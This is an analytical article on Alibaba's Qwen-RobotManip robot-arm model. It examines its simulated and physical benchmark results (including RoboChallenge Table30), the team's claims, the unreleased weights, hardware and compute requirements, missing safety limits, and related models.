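| Qwen-RobotManip, base | 35.9 | 14.9 | 20.1 | 68.6 |
| Qwen-RobotManip, context | 33.8 | 11.2 | 22.6 | 63.9 |
| RLDX-1, as listed by the Qwen team | 33.2 | 5.4 | 27.5 | 63.0 |
| RLDX-1, October leaderboard | 36.0 | 8.5 | 27.9 | 67.6 |
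| REKI | 38.4 | 14.1 | 32.0 | 65.8 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 57.4 | 32.1 | 57.1 | 80.2 |
| Paimon-0 | 58.1 | 36.7 | 55.8 | 79.3 |
| Axiom-0 | 62.3 | 37.6 | 60.1 | 86.2 |

In June, the base version had the best overall score in the team's comparison, 2.7 points above RLDX-1. It trailed RLDX-1 on the longer tasks seen in training, where RLDX-1 scored 27.5% and the context version 22.6%. Its main strength was on unseen tasks, where it scored 14.9%, nearly triple RLDX-1's score, but still failed about six times in seven.

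Qwen-RobotManip later lost its overall lead. *Axiom-0* (Shu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the official leaderboard as it stood on 3 October 2026. Qwen-RobotManip isn't on it, but nine of the listed models have higher overall scores than its 35.9%, including RLDX-1 with an updated 36.0%. Five beat it on unseen tasks. The Axiom-0 model, which starts from Xiaomi's published model, raised the best overall score in that comparison to 62.3%.

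These scores may not come from the same kitchens. The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) notes that the leaderboard entries it lists, including π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1, ran in the kitchens used for pretraining, not in the separate target kitchens. The Qwen team's figures for π0.5 match the leaderboard exactly, but the team doesn't say which kitchens it used to test its own model. If it used the target kitchens, Qwen-RobotManip probably faced a harder test, though that is unlikely to account for a gap of more than 20 points.

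Xiaomi's model also learned from over 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories, according to the subtitle of its paper. That is roughly ten times the amount of data in Qwen-RobotManip's corpus that came from people and physical robots. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the data contributed, but it weakens the Qwen team's suggestion that open data and synthetic copies may be nearly enough.

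The highest scores now come from adding a second system to guide the robot model, without retraining it. In *Body and Soul* (2026), pairing Xiaomi-Robotics-1 with OpenAI's general-purpose model Astra raised overall success from 57.5% to 70.5%, and success on unseen longer tasks from 32.8% to 53.1%. *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) reports 77.0% overall and 71.3% on unseen tasks.

These gains suggest that many failures on unseen tasks come from poor planning, and that a similar addition might improve Qwen-RobotManip's 14.9%. Its developers name such systems as a direction for future work. Better planning wouldn't fix every failure, though. *Body and Soul* audited Xiaomi-Robotics-1's failures and found that in 53% of them, the robot tried the right action on the right object but failed physically. In one, it put a pitcher in a cabinet, and the pitcher tipped over and fell to the floor.

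### The limits of simulated evidence

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their out-of-distribution tests are "still predominantly simulation-based" and call for broader testing in the real world. Simulation lets them run thousands of trials and change one thing at a time, which would be very slow with physical arms. But RoboTwin's randomized scenes have the same rendering and contact physics as the plain scenes used for fine-tuning, so a model that handles new clutter and lighting there can still fail on a real table, where a cup may be slippery or a camera slightly out of calibration.

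## Tests on physical robots: the team's own trials and RoboChallenge

The evidence for Qwen-RobotManip on real hardware comes from only a few hundred trials, partly because a person has to reset the objects after each attempt. The Qwen team reports 165 trials of its own, 40 of which tested transfer from the CobotMagic to the ARX. The staff of RoboChallenge, an outside benchmark, ran another 300.

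### The ALOHA trials

The team ran 75 of its trials on a CobotMagic ALOHA. It fine-tuned the model on 22.9 hours of demonstrations from this robot and tested it on seven familiar tasks, with five trials each. Four further tasks, with ten trials each, added changes such as new objects, cluttered backgrounds or a disco light. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* gives these numbers of successes:

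| Task | Qwen-RobotManip | π0.5 | StarVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the table | 5/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 |
| Stack three bowls in a given order | 5/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 |
| Put a toy melon in a bowl | 5/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 |
| Fold a towel | 4/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| Put a block in a drawer and close it | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Pass a disc between the arms and insert it in a slot | 2/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Stack three blocks | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
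| All familiar tasks | 31/35 (88.6%) | 15/35 (42.9%) | 7/35 (20.0%) |
| Changed: put the named objects in a basket | 10/10 | 8/10 | 0/10 |
| Changed: stack bowls by "left" and "right" | 10/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Changed: put a knife or spoon on a towel | 6/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Changed: put a banana on a towel under a disco light | 9/10 | 6/10 | 0/10 |
| All changed tasks | 35/40 (87.5%) | 15/40 (37.5%) | 0/40 (0.0%) |

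A confidence interval shows how far chance could have shifted these totals. For n trials and an observed success rate p, the 95% Wilson interval is:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 31 successes in 35 trials, this comes to (0.941 ± 0.119) / 1.110, or about 74% to 95%. The interval for π0.5's 15 successes is 28% to 59%. On the changed tasks, the intervals are 74% to 95% for Qwen-RobotManip and 24% to 53% for π0.5. The two models' intervals don't overlap in either case, so chance is unlikely to explain Qwen-RobotManip's lead.

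The scores for single tasks are much weaker evidence. A robot that fails one time in five still completes five trials in a row about a third of the time, so a score of 5/5 doesn't show that the robot is reliable. On the disc task, two successes against none could easily be chance. The drawer and block-stacking tasks each ended five to none, which would be very unlikely if the two models were equally good. Those two tasks account for ten of Qwen-RobotManip's 16 extra successes on the familiar set.

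The choice of tasks also affects the size of the lead. When the Qwen team tested Qwen-VLA on a physical ALOHA a few weeks earlier, π0.5 scored 71.6% in familiar conditions, compared with 42.9% in the Qwen-RobotManip trials. Fine-tuning may also affect the lead. The technical report says that all the models in the ARX trials used the same demonstrations, but for the ALOHA trials it describes only Qwen-RobotManip's fine-tuning.

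Changed conditions may have hurt the model's performance more than the nearly equal totals of 88.6% and 87.5% suggest, because the two sets contain different tasks. None of the changed tasks involves a drawer or a tight-fitting slot, so they may have been easier to begin with.

Bowl stacking is the closest match between the sets. π0.5 stacked the bowls in all five familiar trials, but in only one of ten when the scene was cluttered, the objects were new and the instruction referred to left and right. It could evidently perform the movement, so its failures probably came from the changed scene or the wording. Qwen-RobotManip succeeded in all 15 trials.

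### Who places the objects

The people running a physical test can change its result. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) showed this in *RoboChallenge* by having three kinds of tester run the same models on two tasks: people who had recorded the training demonstrations, people new to the task, and the models' developers.

The developers got the best results because they noticed where the robot tended to succeed and put the objects in those "sweet spots", though the placements looked random. The newcomers' results were less stable because they sometimes found these spots by accident and sometimes placed objects where the model failed.

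The technical report doesn't specify how the Qwen team reset the objects in the ALOHA trials or whether the testers knew which model was running. Bias from either source probably couldn't turn a 0/5 into a 5/5, but it could inflate a smaller lead like the one in the banana task, where Qwen-RobotManip succeeded nine times and π0.5 six.

### Learning from 130 demonstrations

The team also fine-tuned the model on 130 demonstrations from a two-armed ARX robot, with 50 for unscrewing a bottle cap and 20 for each of four other tasks. All three models commanded the gripper's position and orientation. The table counts trials in which the robot finished the last step, and also gives the average success rate over all the steps:

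| Task | Last step, Qwen-RobotManip | Last step, π0.5 | All steps, Qwen-RobotManip | All steps, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put away three fruits | 3/10 | 2/10 | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Open a drawer, put in two blocks, close it | 3/10 | 2/10 | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Fold a towel twice | 3/10 | 1/10 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Pass a screw between the arms and insert it | 0/10 | 0/10 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Unscrew a cap and put the bottle down | 3/10 | 1/10 | 53.3% | 40.0% |
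| All five tasks | 12/50 | 6/50 | 37.5% | 29.7% |

StarVLA never reached the last step of any task, and no model inserted the screw.

Alibaba Cloud advertises "2× prior SOTA", meaning twice the best earlier result, for a group of physical tests that includes this one. In this test, the claim holds only for the last step, which Qwen-RobotManip completed 12 times and π0.5 completed 6 times. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Averaged over all steps, Qwen-RobotManip's success rate is about 1.3 times that of π0.5.

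Of the team's physical tests, the ARX trials come closest to the situation it considers most realistic, a laboratory with only a few demonstrations of its own, so their result deserves more attention than the team gives it. Qwen-RobotManip's lead over π0.5 was much smaller in these trials than in those with 22.9 hours of demonstrations. A laboratory with 20 recordings of a task should expect either model to start the task fairly often but rarely finish it. For example, both models placed the first fruit in nine trials out of ten, but the third in only two or three.

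None of these trials included the from-scratch version of Qwen-RobotManip. They compared complete models, so they can't show how much of the lead comes from the team's pretraining data or its action format.

### How RoboChallenge works

The robotics company Dexmal and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, introduced RoboChallenge in October 2025. Its first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks on or around a table. A single ARX arm performs 11 tasks, an ALOHA another 11, a UR5 six and a Franka two. Each model attempts each task ten times.

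Developers download up to 1,000 demonstrations per task, fine-tune their model and request a test. The model stays on their own computers. It fetches camera images over the internet and sends commands to a queue, and the robot carries them out in order. Yakefu and colleagues chose this setup partly so that developers could use methods such as real-time chunking, which need precise control over timing.

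However, the organizers can't verify which model is running. A developer could switch between models tuned for single tasks while claiming to use one general model, or even have a person steer the robot. RoboChallenge relies on developers' honesty and publishes videos of every trial.

To keep testers from influencing the result, the organizers set aside some demonstrations and use their opening images as templates. The tester's screen overlays the template on the live picture, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. In the organizers' experience, this gives more stable results than using testers who know the task well.

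It also means that every trial starts from a scene like those in the fine-tuning data. The lighting can vary and the cameras can drift slightly, but nobody introduces new objects or deliberately adds clutter. By the Qwen team's standards, Table30 is therefore an in-distribution test, the kind the team criticizes for failing to reveal the value of pretraining. A high rank shows that a model can perform many tasks on physical robots, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would work in an unfamiliar room.

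The process score is out of ten points per trial, divided among the stages of the task. For opening a drawer, the robot gets two points for reaching the drawer, three for turning the gripper towards the handle, four for pulling the drawer open and one for returning to its starting position. It loses half a point for each retry. The trial ends early after more than four failed retries in a row, or if a stage's score falls below zero.

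RoboChallenge has a specialist track, where developers may train a separate model for each task, and a generalist track, where one model has to handle several tasks. In practice, a generalist model handles all the tasks for one type of robot, so an entry such as Qwen-RobotManip's can consist of four fine-tuned models, one for each robot.

### First place as "Lira"

The Qwen team entered the generalist track anonymously as "Lira_generalist" and succeeded in 45% of trials, with a process score of 59.83. DM0, the strongest rival in the team's table, scored 37% and 48.43. Alibaba describes this as a 20% lead, which is a relative figure. The success rates differ by 8 percentage points.

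According to 李's Chinese report on the release, *阿里发布具身大模型Qwen-Robot系列，三大模型让机器人学会“边走、边看、边思考”*, second place went to "Atlas", another version of Qwen-RobotManip. DM0 was therefore third. The technical report lists no Atlas results and doesn't explain how that version differed. If the ranking followed success rates, Atlas scored between 37% and 45%.

Lira's lead over DM0 is probably real on these 30 tasks. If RoboChallenge repeated all the trials, chance would typically shift the difference by about 2.7 points. Changes in lighting or equipment between test days could add to that. A different set of 30 tasks could shift the difference by about 6 points, because the two models have such different strengths.

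The comparison with π0.5 is less fair. The team lists π0.5's generalist entry at 17.67%, the same score that Yakefu and colleagues reported in October 2025. College volunteers fine-tuned that entry on only about 50 demonstrations per task. The Qwen team fine-tunes on all the demonstrations available for each benchmark, according to Alibaba Cloud, and Table30 provides up to 1,000 per task. That difference could account for much of the 27-point gap.

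A fairer comparison is π0.5's specialist entry, for which RoboChallenge's staff trained 30 separate models on the full data. It had a success rate of about 43% and a process score of about 62. Lira matched those scores with one model per robot, which is a substantial achievement for a generalist, but it hardly beat the older model when both had all the data.

The team used joint control for this entry, so the robots never carried out camera-frame movements. Pretraining with the camera-frame format may still have helped, since the same network learned from both kinds of command. The ranking can't show whether it did, because the team didn't enter a version pretrained without that format.

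### Inside the 45% average

Successes by robot show where the lead over DM0 comes from:

| Robot | Trials | Qwen-RobotManip | DM0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA, two arms | 110 | 46 (41.8%) | 21 (19.1%) | +25 |
| ARX, one arm | 110 | 51 (46.4%) | 50 (45.5%) | +1 |
| UR5, one arm | 60 | 31 (51.7%) | 35 (58.3%) | −4 |
| Franka, one arm | 20 | 7 (35.0%) | 5 (25.0%) | +2 |
| All | 300 | 135 (45.0%) | 111 (37.0%) | +24 |

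The whole lead comes from the ALOHA. On the three single-armed robots, DM0 succeeded 90 times and Qwen-RobotManip 89.

The team attributes this to the many two-armed recordings in its pretraining data, to which the videos converted from human hands add more. This is plausible, since all 15 synthesized robots have two arms, and their data makes up about 83% of the corpus's hours when combined with the real and simulated two-armed recordings. But the team didn't enter a version trained without this data, so the explanation remains untested on physical robots.

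The team also picks out eight tasks that need close coordination between the arms. Qwen-RobotManip averages 40% on them, against 21.2% for π0.5's generalist entry and 16.2% for DM0. π0.5's specialist models average 41.2%. Turning on a tap, putting a pen in a pencil case and sweeping up rubbish account for 26 of Qwen-RobotManip's 32 successes.

The following table sets some of the best and worst results beside those of π0.5. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent, then the process score:

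| Task | Robot | Qwen-RobotManip | DM0 | π0.5, generalist | π0.5, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack paper cups and shelve them | ARX | 70 / 83 | 10 / 54 | 0 / 31 | 0 / 48 |
| Put a pen in a pencil case | ALOHA | 90 / 95 | 20 / 40 | 50 / 63.5 | 80 / 89.5 |
| Pour fries onto a plate | ALOHA | 30 / 56 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 30 / 38 |
| Sort four electronic products | ARX | 50 / 60.4 | 0 / 18.4 | 0 / 22.5 | 40 / 68.6 |
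| Wipe the table and discard the tissue | ARX | 0 / 72.5 | 0 / 47.5 | 10 / 28 | 0 / 46 |
| Open a drawer | ARX | 0 / 47 | 90 / 95 | 50 / 80 | 40 / 60.5 |
| Put a can opener in a drawer | ALOHA | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 20 / 38 | 80 / 77.5 |
| Shred scrap paper | UR5 | 0 / 15 | 30 / 45 | 20 / 36 | 0 / 36 |

Qwen-RobotManip scores 0% on eight of the 30 tasks. Four are in the table. The other four are watering a plant, sticking tape to a box, sorting books and pressing three buttons in order. DM0 also scores 0% on these four.

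The drawer is the most surprising failure, since DM0 opens it nine times in ten. Qwen-RobotManip apparently reached the handle almost every time but failed to pull the drawer open. A robot that lines up with the handle but never opens the drawer earns five points per trial, or 50 over ten trials. Six retries would lower that to 47, which is Qwen-RobotManip's process score.

The model can handle some drawers, since it opened and closed one in all five of the team's ALOHA trials. The can opener task shows the opposite pattern, with a process score of zero, so the robot earned no lasting credit even for the early stages. Because results differ so sharply between similar tasks, the 45% average is a poor guide to how the model would do on any particular task.

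When wiping the table, Qwen-RobotManip had the highest process score of any model in the team's comparison, 72.5, but it never completed the task. It usually got through most of it and then missed something essential.

Some of the remaining zeros may reflect a weakness common to many robot models. Yakefu and colleagues found that their baselines averaged 5% on tasks where the same image can appear at different stages, because those models used only the current images. Pressing three buttons in order is probably such a task, since a button can look the same before and after the robot presses it. The Qwen team's context version might do better on these tasks, but the team lists its RoboChallenge entry under the base version's name, so the entry probably ran without history.

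### Pouring the fries

To pour the fries, the ALOHA has to hold the box still with its left arm, open it with the right, pick it up and tip the contents onto a plate. Each movement depends on the one before, so if the left arm lets the box slide, the right arm can't open it.

Qwen-RobotManip completed the sequence in three of ten trials. In the DM0 trial that the team illustrates, the right arm never got into position to grip the box. DM0's process score of 6 out of 100 suggests it rarely got further in the other trials.

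Qwen-RobotManip is the only generalist model to succeed at this task among those the team and Alibaba Cloud compare, though both call it the only model to succeed. In October 2025, the specialist version of π0.5 also scored 30%, and specialist π0, an older model, scored 40%. Ten trials each are too few to distinguish these three scores. Earlier models could therefore already pour the fries when trained only for that task. Qwen-RobotManip's advance is that the same model also handles the ALOHA's ten other tasks.

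The same applies to the team's claim that Qwen-RobotManip succeeds 36.7% of the time on six especially hard tasks, against 5% for earlier generalist models. Qwen-RobotManip leads on all six. On the six tasks in the same results where DM0's lead is largest, DM0 is ahead by about 37 points, slightly more than the 32-point gap on the team's six, mostly because of the drawer task.

### Sorting, dropping and trying again

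In the sorting task, a single ARX arm has to put four electronic products into four baskets. In one trial, Qwen-RobotManip picked up a product and dropped it twice, then carried it to the right basket on the third attempt, and the trial counted as a success. In the DM0 trial that the team shows for comparison, the arm also tried three times but never got a secure grip.

The team describes such retrying as "emergent" and reports that it also occurred in placing, pouring, folding, wiping and sweeping. In the technical report, the team hypothesizes that the pretraining data contains failed attempts followed by corrections, and that the model learned from these to recover from failures. Alibaba Cloud states as fact that the behavior "emerges from pretraining at scale, not from explicit programming".

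The second half of that sentence is easy to believe, since the published design includes no rule for retrying. The team doesn't provide the evidence needed to support the first half, and the retrying has at least two other possible sources. The Table30 demonstrations used for fine-tuning may contain corrections. Any model that regularly takes new images should also retry sometimes, because once the product is back on the table and the gripper is empty, the scene looks much like the start of the task, where the demonstrations show the robot picking the product up.

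Retrying also predates Qwen-RobotManip. RoboChallenge's scoring rules already penalized it in October 2025, eight months before the model's release. That month, π0.5's generalist entry put a cup on a coaster in seven of ten trials but had a process score of 63. Seven flawless successes would have earned 70, so it must have lost points in successful trials, either by retrying or by skipping optional stages. DM0 also retried in the sorting task, making three attempts, and Qwen-RobotManip's advantage in that example was a better grip.

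The team writes that retrying is hard to capture in a single number, but RoboChallenge's scores and public videos give some evidence of it. Qwen-RobotManip put three plates in a rack in all ten trials, with a process score of 87.5. If retries account for all the missing points, it retried 25 times. Someone could count from the videos how often each model drops an object and how often it then recovers. To test the role of pretraining, the team could fine-tune the version it trained from scratch on the same demonstrations and compare the recovery rates.

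### The standings since June

Qwen-RobotManip's 45% is no longer close to the best result on Table30. *榜单之外*, a November 2026 article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reported that the top-ranked model had changed several times in the benchmark's first year, and that the highest success rate had risen from a little over 40% to nearly 70%.

The article names neither the leading model nor its track. Its starting figure fits π0.5's specialist entry, so the article may be describing the best result on either track. It is therefore unclear whether Qwen-RobotManip still led the generalist track at the start of December 2026.

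RoboChallenge's page on Hugging Face listed only the original Table30 dataset in June 2026, though the "v1" in the benchmark's current name suggests a successor. Other researchers have started to re-score the entries from the public videos. PRM-as-a-Judge's *Leaderboard* (2026) uses a separate AI model to judge how far each attempt progressed. It was updated on 20 March, three months before Alibaba announced its results.

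RoboChallenge also leaves the fine-tuning to each model's developers, so it doesn't measure what other people could do with the same model. 智东西 describes a contest that came closer to testing this. It used a different model, LingBot-VLA 2.0, but the same type of CobotMagic robot. Fifteen teams had 48 hours to adapt the model to three tasks, starting from 647 shared demonstrations. Some of the test objects, including a star fruit, were missing from those demonstrations, so the teams had to record their own. One team added more than a hundred and still failed to beat its first-round score, because the new recordings didn't match the test closely enough.

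## Release, access and what a user needs

An outside team would need Qwen-RobotManip's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, to adapt the model in a contest like that. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* suggests that anyone can get them. After comparing the base and context versions, the Qwen team writes "We therefore release both" and leaves the choice to users. But according to the Fontaine blog's notes on the technical report, dated 9 August 2026, the team says in the project's GitHub README that it does not "currently" plan to publish the weights of this model or of Qwen-RobotNav.

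The README is probably more reliable because it deals specifically with the weights. The sentence in the technical report may reflect an earlier plan or refer to customers who use the model through Alibaba's cloud. The word "currently" leaves room for a later release, but in August neither version was available to download.

### What is public

| Item | Status | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | public since 16 June 2026, revised 17 June | CC BY 4.0 |
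| GitHub repository | public, documentation only (9 August) | none listed (29 July) |
| Code for training and running the model | not public (9 August) | none |
| Weights of the base version | not public, no plan to release them (9 August) | none |
| Weights of the context version | not public, no plan to release them (9 August) | none |
| Videos converted from human hands to robots | not public (9 August) | none |
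| RoboTwin-IF and RoboTwin-XE | described in the technical report, no download link | none stated |

The Qwen team last updated the Qwen-RobotManip repository on 29 June, according to a 29 July copy of the team's GitHub page. The page lists no programming language or licence for the repository. For Qwen-AgentWorld, another of the team's projects, it lists Python and the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others use and modify the software.

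The technical report's CC BY 4.0 licence lets anyone copy and adapt its text and figures, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. That helps someone who wants to rebuild the model, but it gives no access to the model itself.

The missing benchmarks matter because the Qwen team hopes they will raise the standard for testing robot models across the field. RoboTwin-XE should be fairly easy to approximate, since it puts different arms into existing RoboTwin tasks. RoboTwin-IF is harder to approximate. Its Pick-Diverse-Object suite, for example, draws four objects from a pool of 12 and names the target by colour and noun, but the technical report doesn't list the full pool or the instruction templates set aside for testing. Scores from a rebuilt version would therefore not be strictly comparable with the team's.

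Without the weights, outsiders can't rerun the simulated tests either. RoboChallenge's staff ran that benchmark's trials themselves and published the videos, so the Fontaine notes go too far in calling all the numbers unverifiable. But some of the physical tests have no published results. Alibaba Cloud counts more than 80 real-world tasks in the evaluation, while the technical report gives scores for 50 (RoboChallenge's 30 and 20 of the team's own).

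### The cloud pilots

Chen reported that when Alibaba announced its three robot models on 16 June, it said selected Alibaba Cloud enterprise clients were already testing them. Chen doesn't name the clients or give a price. Chen also doesn't specify which of the three models each client was testing, so the pilots aren't evidence that any business had used Qwen-RobotManip to control a robotic arm.

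The team already runs the model on a remote server, so a hosted service would suit its setup. It would also let Alibaba sell access without giving out the weights. Alibaba Cloud's article on the model gives no price or hardware requirements. No later disclosures about customers, prices or deployments are known.

### What a user has to supply

The robot has to fit the 80-dimensional vector. An arm with an eighth joint, for example, would need one of the spare dimensions, and pretraining may have taught the model nothing useful about that dimension.

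Joint control also requires the user to match the conventions of the pretraining data. If a user's software counts an elbow bend as positive and the pretraining data counts it as negative, the model's first commands could bend the elbow the wrong way. The technical report doesn't list these conventions or specify which of the seven joint slots a six-joint arm leaves empty. Fine-tuning can teach the model a different convention, but the model then makes less use of what it learned about joints in pretraining. For end-effector control, the user needs software that converts gripper poses into joint angles.

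Camera-frame control requires calibrated cameras both when recording demonstrations and when running the robot. The user has to know each camera's position, orientation and lens properties. Keeping a camera still may matter more than measuring its direction perfectly. If the measured direction is wrong by the same 4 degrees in the demonstrations and on the working robot, the error largely cancels, because the software converts movements into the camera's frame and back with the same mistake. If someone knocks the camera by 4 degrees after calibration, a 20-centimetre movement towards a cup ends about 1.4 centimetres off. The model can try to correct this using new images, but its next movement will be off by the same angle.

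Users without calibrated cameras can choose joint control or the mode that measures gripper movements relative to the robot's base. The team used joint control for RoboChallenge but gives no separate results for the base-relative mode. The Fontaine notes call camera-frame control a poor fit for uncalibrated hobby arms. That is fair, but the Qwen team's remark about sensitivity to calibration errors, which the notes cite as support, was about the more compact formula the team rejected.

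The model also needs its written prompt. A user can probably omit the three fields that the team sometimes dropped in training, but should always state which side the camera views the arm from.

Every published physical test followed fine-tuning on demonstrations recorded on the same type of robot, and 130 demonstrations from the ARX were too few for the model to finish most of its trials. These results don't support Li's statement at the launch that the model needs only a small amount of interaction feedback to adapt to new hardware. The context version is meant to adapt without further training, but the team reports no physical test of it on a robot for which it had no demonstrations.

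Users have to check these recordings carefully because the team turns its data filters off for fine-tuning. If the camera and joint data are out of sync by half a second, the model will learn to pair each picture with the wrong movement. To repeat the mixed fine-tuning that improved the RoboTwin-IF score, users would first have to download the original datasets and clean and convert them, because it uses the processed pretraining data.

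### Computing needs

The technical report does not specify a graphics card for training or running the model, but the published dimensions allow a rough estimate of the memory needed. The two networks have about 4.2 billion parameters, so at the usual two bytes each, the weights would take up a little over 8 gigabytes. A good consumer graphics card could hold them and still have room for the images. Fine-tuning every parameter takes much more memory, because common methods store about 16 bytes per parameter. The total is nearly 70 gigabytes before counting the images, which is more than a single consumer card can hold.

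Running the model on a computer mounted on the robot is harder. A commenter in the June 2026 Hacker News thread *Was it expected that Qwen is working on this?* described the models in Alibaba's suite as small but still "huge/expensive for current edge hardware", meaning computers on or near the robot. The commenter also pointed out that nobody could use the models anyway without weights or training scripts.

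A remote server avoids that problem but makes the arm dependent on the network. Real-time chunking hides the delay only if the next action chunk arrives before the current one runs out. At 30 commands a second, a chunk of 16 commands lasts about half a second and a chunk of 50 lasts 1.7 seconds. The technical report gives neither the chunk length nor a measured delay, so a user can't calculate how long a network interruption the arm could tolerate. It also doesn't describe what the arm does when the commands run out.

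Someone trying to repeat the pretraining would also lack other settings, including the learning rates, batch size, number of steps and number of graphics cards. For fine-tuning, the team reports 80,000 steps in its data-scaling experiment but doesn't give the number of cards.

### Safety limits and knowing when to stop

The technical report specifies no limits on the arm's speed, force or working area, and describes no system for detecting people nearby. The user would have to enforce such limits in the robot's own controller and provide an emergency stop. These omissions are normal for a research model, but they matter more for one that may be used outside a laboratory.

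The common vector has no designated place for force measurements, although RH20T, one of the pretraining datasets, includes them. If a drawer jams, the model has to infer this from the camera images and from the joints having moved less than commanded. The base version can't compare movement with commands directly because it doesn't receive its past commands, but the context version can, at least in principle.

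The action format also has no way to signal that a task is finished or has failed. RoboChallenge's testers stop a robot after too many failed retries in a row, but other users would need their own way to decide when it should give up. Alibaba Cloud's demonstration videos show one possible solution, in which another model, Qwen-Omni, watches the scene, proposes tasks aloud and judges whether the arm has completed them. The article doesn't give a success rate for this combination or say how often Qwen-Omni judges correctly.

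For larger jobs, a user would also need something to plan the steps. The Hacker News commenter gives the example of clearing snow from a driveway. A language model would choose a strip to clear, Qwen-RobotNav would drive the robot there, and Qwen-RobotManip would handle the plow. The language model would then check the result and choose the next strip. The job can still fail even if each component works on its own, for instance if the robot parks where its arm can't reach the snow.

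### Use by others and possible successors

Because Qwen-RobotManip's weights are not available, other groups have mainly been able to reuse its ideas. The closest thing to an outside reproduction is REKI, by Marrie and colleagues, which tests parts of the design but not Alibaba's trained model. There are no known outside fine-tunes of that model.

The Fontaine notes describe a plan to test the data cleaning on their author's 229 hours of recordings, some of which hobbyists made with small, inexpensive SO-100 and SO-101 arms. The plan is to apply the filters for sudden jumps, mismatches between commands and movements, and extreme values, then train with and without the rejected recordings and compare the prediction errors. The Qwen team didn't publish such a comparison, so even a small one would be useful, though it wouldn't measure whether the arm completes more tasks.

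A similarly named model, *MiniCPM-RobotManip*, is easier to obtain. It comes from OpenBMB, the Chinese open-source group behind the small MiniCPM language models, and has a public repository on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, with files in a standard format for weights. A copy of its model card lists 1.5 billion parameters, a little over a third as many as Qwen-RobotManip has. According to the card, it outperforms π0.5 and Qwen-VLA in "representative evaluations", using one set of weights for all the tasks.

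Qwen-RobotManip's context version reprocesses past images in every cycle. OpenBMB's card instead describes a streaming method that keeps 60 past frames while cutting the computation per step from 125 trillion operations to 3.3 trillion. If that holds on real robots, it would make using past images much more practical for a computer mounted on the arm.

It is not established whether OpenBMB's action format matches Alibaba's. To show that OpenBMB borrowed it, the state vectors would have to hold the same quantities in the same positions, and the gripper movements would have to follow the same camera-frame formula. The similar name is not enough evidence, and a state vector of the same length wouldn't be either.

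There is no known successor to Qwen-RobotManip from Alibaba. The nearest thing to a continuation is Ego2Robot, the later version of the video-conversion pipeline.
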